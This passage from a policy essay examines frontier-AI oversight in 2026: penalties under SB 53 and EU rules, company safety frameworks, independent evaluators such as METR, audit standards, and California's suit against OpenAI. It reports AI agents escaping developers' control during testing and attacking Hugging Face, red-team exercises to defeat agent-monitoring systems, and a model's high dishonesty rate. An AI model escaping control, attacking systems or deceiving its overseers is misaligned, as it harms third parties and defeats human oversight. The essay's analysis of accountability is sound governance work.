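Gallagher doubts that California's maximum penalty of $1 million deters anyone, since Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in yearly revenue in early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European maximum penalty for the same company would be about $600 million.

The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that SB 53 gives to nobody. The European rules are weakest in their wording. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Evaluators often get limited access and little time, and a company could argue that this is appropriate.

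None of these rules had led to a publicly known fine by early December 2026. The best-known accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, which claimed in February that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Under a law of this kind, the dispute is about what OpenAI meant by its own rule.

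### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, suggesting that it would make every company spell out how it evaluates and reduces risk. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The law did not cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than that policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them.

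When Anthropic published the new framework, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. It wanted that policy to reflect its view of best practice, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it. This is reasonable, because a company that puts its most ambitious promises into a legal document becomes liable for every slip, while a less ambitious rival avoids that risk.

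Suppose a company makes ten precise promises and has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that it breaks at least one is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

A company that makes one such promise has a 5% chance. If the law punishes broken promises but sets no minimum for what a company must promise, a good lawyer will advise the company to promise less.

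Anthropic's choice had a practical effect within weeks. In early February 2026, it ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its research threshold. Its voluntary policy still required it to show this or act as though the model had crossed the threshold. If that policy had been its legal framework, California's attorney general could have asked whether 16 survey responses were enough evidence. Because it was not the legal framework, breaking the rule would have been embarrassing but probably not illegal.

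But SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, which it did later that month. The law lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Gallagher therefore asks for minimum standards and some barrier to weakening commitments, as well as independent verification.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on laws much older and broader than SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. A breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice, but Xinhua mentions no claim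 under SB 53.

The state's two main arguments are that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that it endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack.

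The state is seeking $2,500 per proven violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two would owe only $400,000 in total, though the court could count differently. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and binding orders to change how the company works, which are probably a greater threat to OpenAI.

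The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may use different definitions, and no court has examined either yet. No voluntary review had produced the higher figure, but Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, and a company can't turn away an attorney general the way it can turn away an evaluator.

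The suit, though, came after a model had broken into another company. A state would find it harder to bring the same case over a test result that predicted such a break-in.

### Checking whether a company kept its own rules

The most modest proposal is to have an outsider check whether a company followed its own framework. This would address the weakness in the OpenAI dispute, where OpenAI both wrote an unclear rule and decided what it meant. A reviewer could have told xAI in minutes that a dishonesty rate of 71.9% exceeded its limit, and might have noticed that Anthropic's biological filters had been off for some traffic.

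Practical checks of this sort do find problems. METR's *Updates* page lists two in 2026, each a three-week attempt to defeat a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. A METR employee carried out the first at Anthropic in March, and a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the second at OpenAI in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Such findings are easier to act on than an opinion about whether risk is "very low", because engineers can reproduce the fault and fix it.

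But a compliance review can't be stricter than the rules it checks. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework, which she thinks "was designed to be easy to pass." A formal certificate could even leave the public worse informed if people took it to mean the company's models were safe.

### Taking the standard out of the companies' hands

Gallagher proposes having an outside body write the standard, as in American accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit with technical expertise, writes the rules for company accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. An equivalent body for AI could decide what a framework must contain and how strong the evidence for a rule-out must be. A company could then no longer lower its legal risk just by publishing a less detailed document.

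Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators. The government would define the outcomes it wants, and competing private regulators would develop the technical methods for achieving them under its oversight. This would help because standards boards, like legislatures, may be too slow or lack the necessary expertise.

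The competition worries me more than the private ownership. If developers can choose among regulators, a regulator can win business by being easy to satisfy, and the disputed research on Fitch's growth suggests that this could happen. The government would have to be willing to revoke a lenient regulator's licence. To do that, it would need its own evidence of leniency, and getting that evidence would require some of the expertise that the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

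*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* makes a narrower proposal. It suggests that companies hand their internal tests to outside organisations, which would keep the questions private, run them on different companies' models and share the results. The proposal is modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published standardised crash test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because they want strong ratings. Common testing would make it harder for a company to choose a method that makes its model look good, though it would not settle what score is dangerous.

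### Who chooses and pays the assessor

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. It suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That would be about $10 million to $50 million each for the leading companies, whose capital expenditure then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion.

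Koivula and Tlaie propose paying assessors from a central fund and assigning them centrally, so that a company could not pick a friendly assessor or drop a harsh one. They would also rotate assessors after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliate. The Gujarat experiment supports central payment and assignment, but it tested them together with rechecks, so a fund alone might achieve less.

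Money is not always the main obstacle. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 without charging the companies it assesses. A fund would matter more to small organisations that can't attract such donors. But money won't get either kind of organisation into a company that refuses access, so the fund would need a rule, or a law, requiring contributing companies to admit whichever assessor the fund selects.

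### Saying how much an audit can prove

Readers currently have trouble telling a brief look at a company's documents from a thorough investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how its managers make safety decisions. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

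The paper recommends level 1, which corresponds to best practice as of January 2026, as a baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so a company that wanted to prove it wasn't deceiving its auditor would have no way to do it.

The levels would make it harder for a company or a journalist to present a clean result from a brief assessment as proof of safety. Brundage and colleagues also propose that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Under that rule, Google could have relied on a November test of Gemini 3 Pro after an update only if the auditor's listed assumptions still held.

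Other parts of the plan address auditors' incentives. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper expects insurance and government purchasing to encourage companies to take part. Both are weaker than a legal duty, and a company with plenty of private customers could ignore them.

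### What METR gained at Anthropic

*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that should not be called audits. METR ran all of these tests under nondisclosure agreements, so it had no right to share its findings outside the AI companies.

The terms changed most in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving this access. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said it was using evaluators instead of publishing everything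 because some of its information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive.

METR had published its own approach to risk assessment a day earlier, and its November reviews cite that approach as the basis for their disclosures about redactions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication. Put together, the arrangement looks like this:

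| Matter | METR's rights | What stays with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Office space, company equipment and internal tools for six staff | The decision to offer access and to continue it |
| Publication | To publish its results without a veto | The right to redact non-public information |
| Redactions | To disclose them and say whether findings depend on them | The reasons for each one, beyond a general explanation |
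| Safety decisions | To assess the risk and criticise the company's reasoning | Whether to train, use or release a model |

Giving up the veto is an improvement. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have stopped a critical review altogether. Under the November terms, it could only make visible cuts to the review, and METR could tell readers how much was missing.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay appeared before Anthropic published the new terms, but two of its objections still apply to them. First, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators work for the state. Second, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an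 accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. In November it told the public that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, even with a good record.

Anthropic's second major evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, raises a different concern because it makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while also auditing it. Accenture's position is not necessarily comparable, but a firm that gains when its clients adopt AI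 has a reason to find that AI is safe to adopt. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

### Rules that go out of date

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has said that SB 53 is arguably better because it doesn't prescribe what a framework must contain. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead.

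Plenty of evidence supports his view. Anthropic's automated research tests stopped being informative within a few model generations. xAI's numerical limit was clear, but it applied to a measure that had little connection to catastrophe. If a legislature had written either into law in 2025, it would now be enforcing a bad test.

His argument is weaker against rules about procedure. Three such rules would apply whichever test is current: stating before testing what result would count as dangerous, reporting every run instead of only the best one, and letting an outsider repeat a random sample. A standards body could set these rules and leave the tests themselves to technologists, who could update them every few months. Ball is one of the many coauthors of Brundage and colleagues' paper, though authorship did not commit anyone to all of its claims.

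More fundamentally, Cotra thinks there may not yet be a good test to prescribe for whether a model would try to undermine human control. If so, an honest standard would sometimes have to record the result as "unknown". The important choice is then what a company must do after that result. Anthropic's 2025 policy specified this, but its current policy mostly leaves the decision to the company.

### Secrets, penalties and candour

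Companies can fairly object to publishing everything, because a full account could help competitors and show attackers the weaknesses in a company's monitoring. Attackers could also steal secrets that a company shares with an evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key it held for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

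Tiered disclosure would address most of this problem. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while giving the public a summary or redacted version. METR had suggested something similar in 2025, with information shared through government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. If a regulator could read the redacted parts, someone outside the company could judge whether each redaction was justified.

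METR also recognised that disclosure rules may encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. This resembles Karnofsky's argument that ruinous consequences distort the assessment. A little algebra shows when a penalty has this effect. Suppose that reporting a problem honestly costs a company $R$, including any delay. If it hides the problem, outsiders discover this with probability $d$ and impose a penalty $H$. Honesty is the cheaper choice only when

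$$R < dH.$$

If outsiders discover one hidden problem in five and the penalty is California's $1 million, the fine alone deters a company from hiding a problem only when reporting it would cost less than $200,000. That is about five minutes of Anthropic's early 2026 revenue, and far less than any serious delay to a frontier model would cost. With the European maximum of $600 million, the threshold is $120 million, or roughly two days of revenue. Reputation, lawsuits and conscience also discourage hiding problems, so companies are more honest than these figures suggest, but California's fines contribute little to that honesty.

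The formula also shows that heavier penalties need not discourage candour if they fall on concealment. Raising $H$ makes reporting more attractive, while punishing a company for the finding itself raises $R$ and makes reporting less attractive. Lawmakers could therefore be lenient with a developer that promptly reports a crossed threshold and severe with one that conceals it. They can also raise $d$ by protecting whistleblowers or giving investigators more power to demand documents. None of these measures affects a company that avoids running the test, so some tests would have to be compulsory.

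### What makes a finding credible

Outsiders have reason to believe a negative or clean finding if the assessor had enough access to discover a problem. The assessor needs access to the model without its usual filters, the records of failed and repeated tests, and the staff who made the decision. METR's reviewers in October had none of these.

The assessor has to be independent of the company in how it is appointed as well as how it is paid. METR takes no fees, but Anthropic chose it and can decline to renew the arrangement. A fixed term that the company could not cut short would help, even without a pooled fund.

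Someone, preferably outside the company, has to define a failing result in advance and set a rule for results that are neither clear passes nor clear failures. Existing arrangements neglect this requirement most. It is also easy to meet, because writing down a cutoff before a survey requires no new science and reveals no secrets.

Finally, the assessor must be free to publish at least the conclusion, its level of confidence and the fact of any redaction. METR now has this freedom at Anthropic. The two American government bodies that test models hardly have it, since one has stopped publishing its research and the other's methods are secret.

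### What gives a finding consequences

A credible finding can still have no effect. METR suggested in its November review that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its research threshold, but under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has. METR's opinion therefore didn't trigger any safeguard, delay or further review.

A modest start would be to require the company to respond to a negative finding within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. It would have to either accept the finding and say what it will do, or publish its reasons for rejecting it. If it did neither, some manageable measure would apply automatically, such as tighter limits on internal use.

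Someone must also be able to stop a release if the response is inadequate. It should probably be someone other than the assessor, because an assessor with that power would know that a harsh finding would halt a product worth billions, and would feel some of the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. OpenAI formally has such a decision-maker. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's restructuring agreement with California requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring, described the committee as able to halt a release even when OpenAI's thresholds would allow it. Because the committee is part of OpenAI, its independence depends on its members.

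The European Commission is outside the companies, can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and can order the model off the market. No other body discussed here combines those powers. The Commission has not yet publicly used them against a frontier model, and they are designed mainly for models already on sale. A sales ban would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during an internal test. California's suit relies on old laws, but it asks a court to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models before they go on sale.
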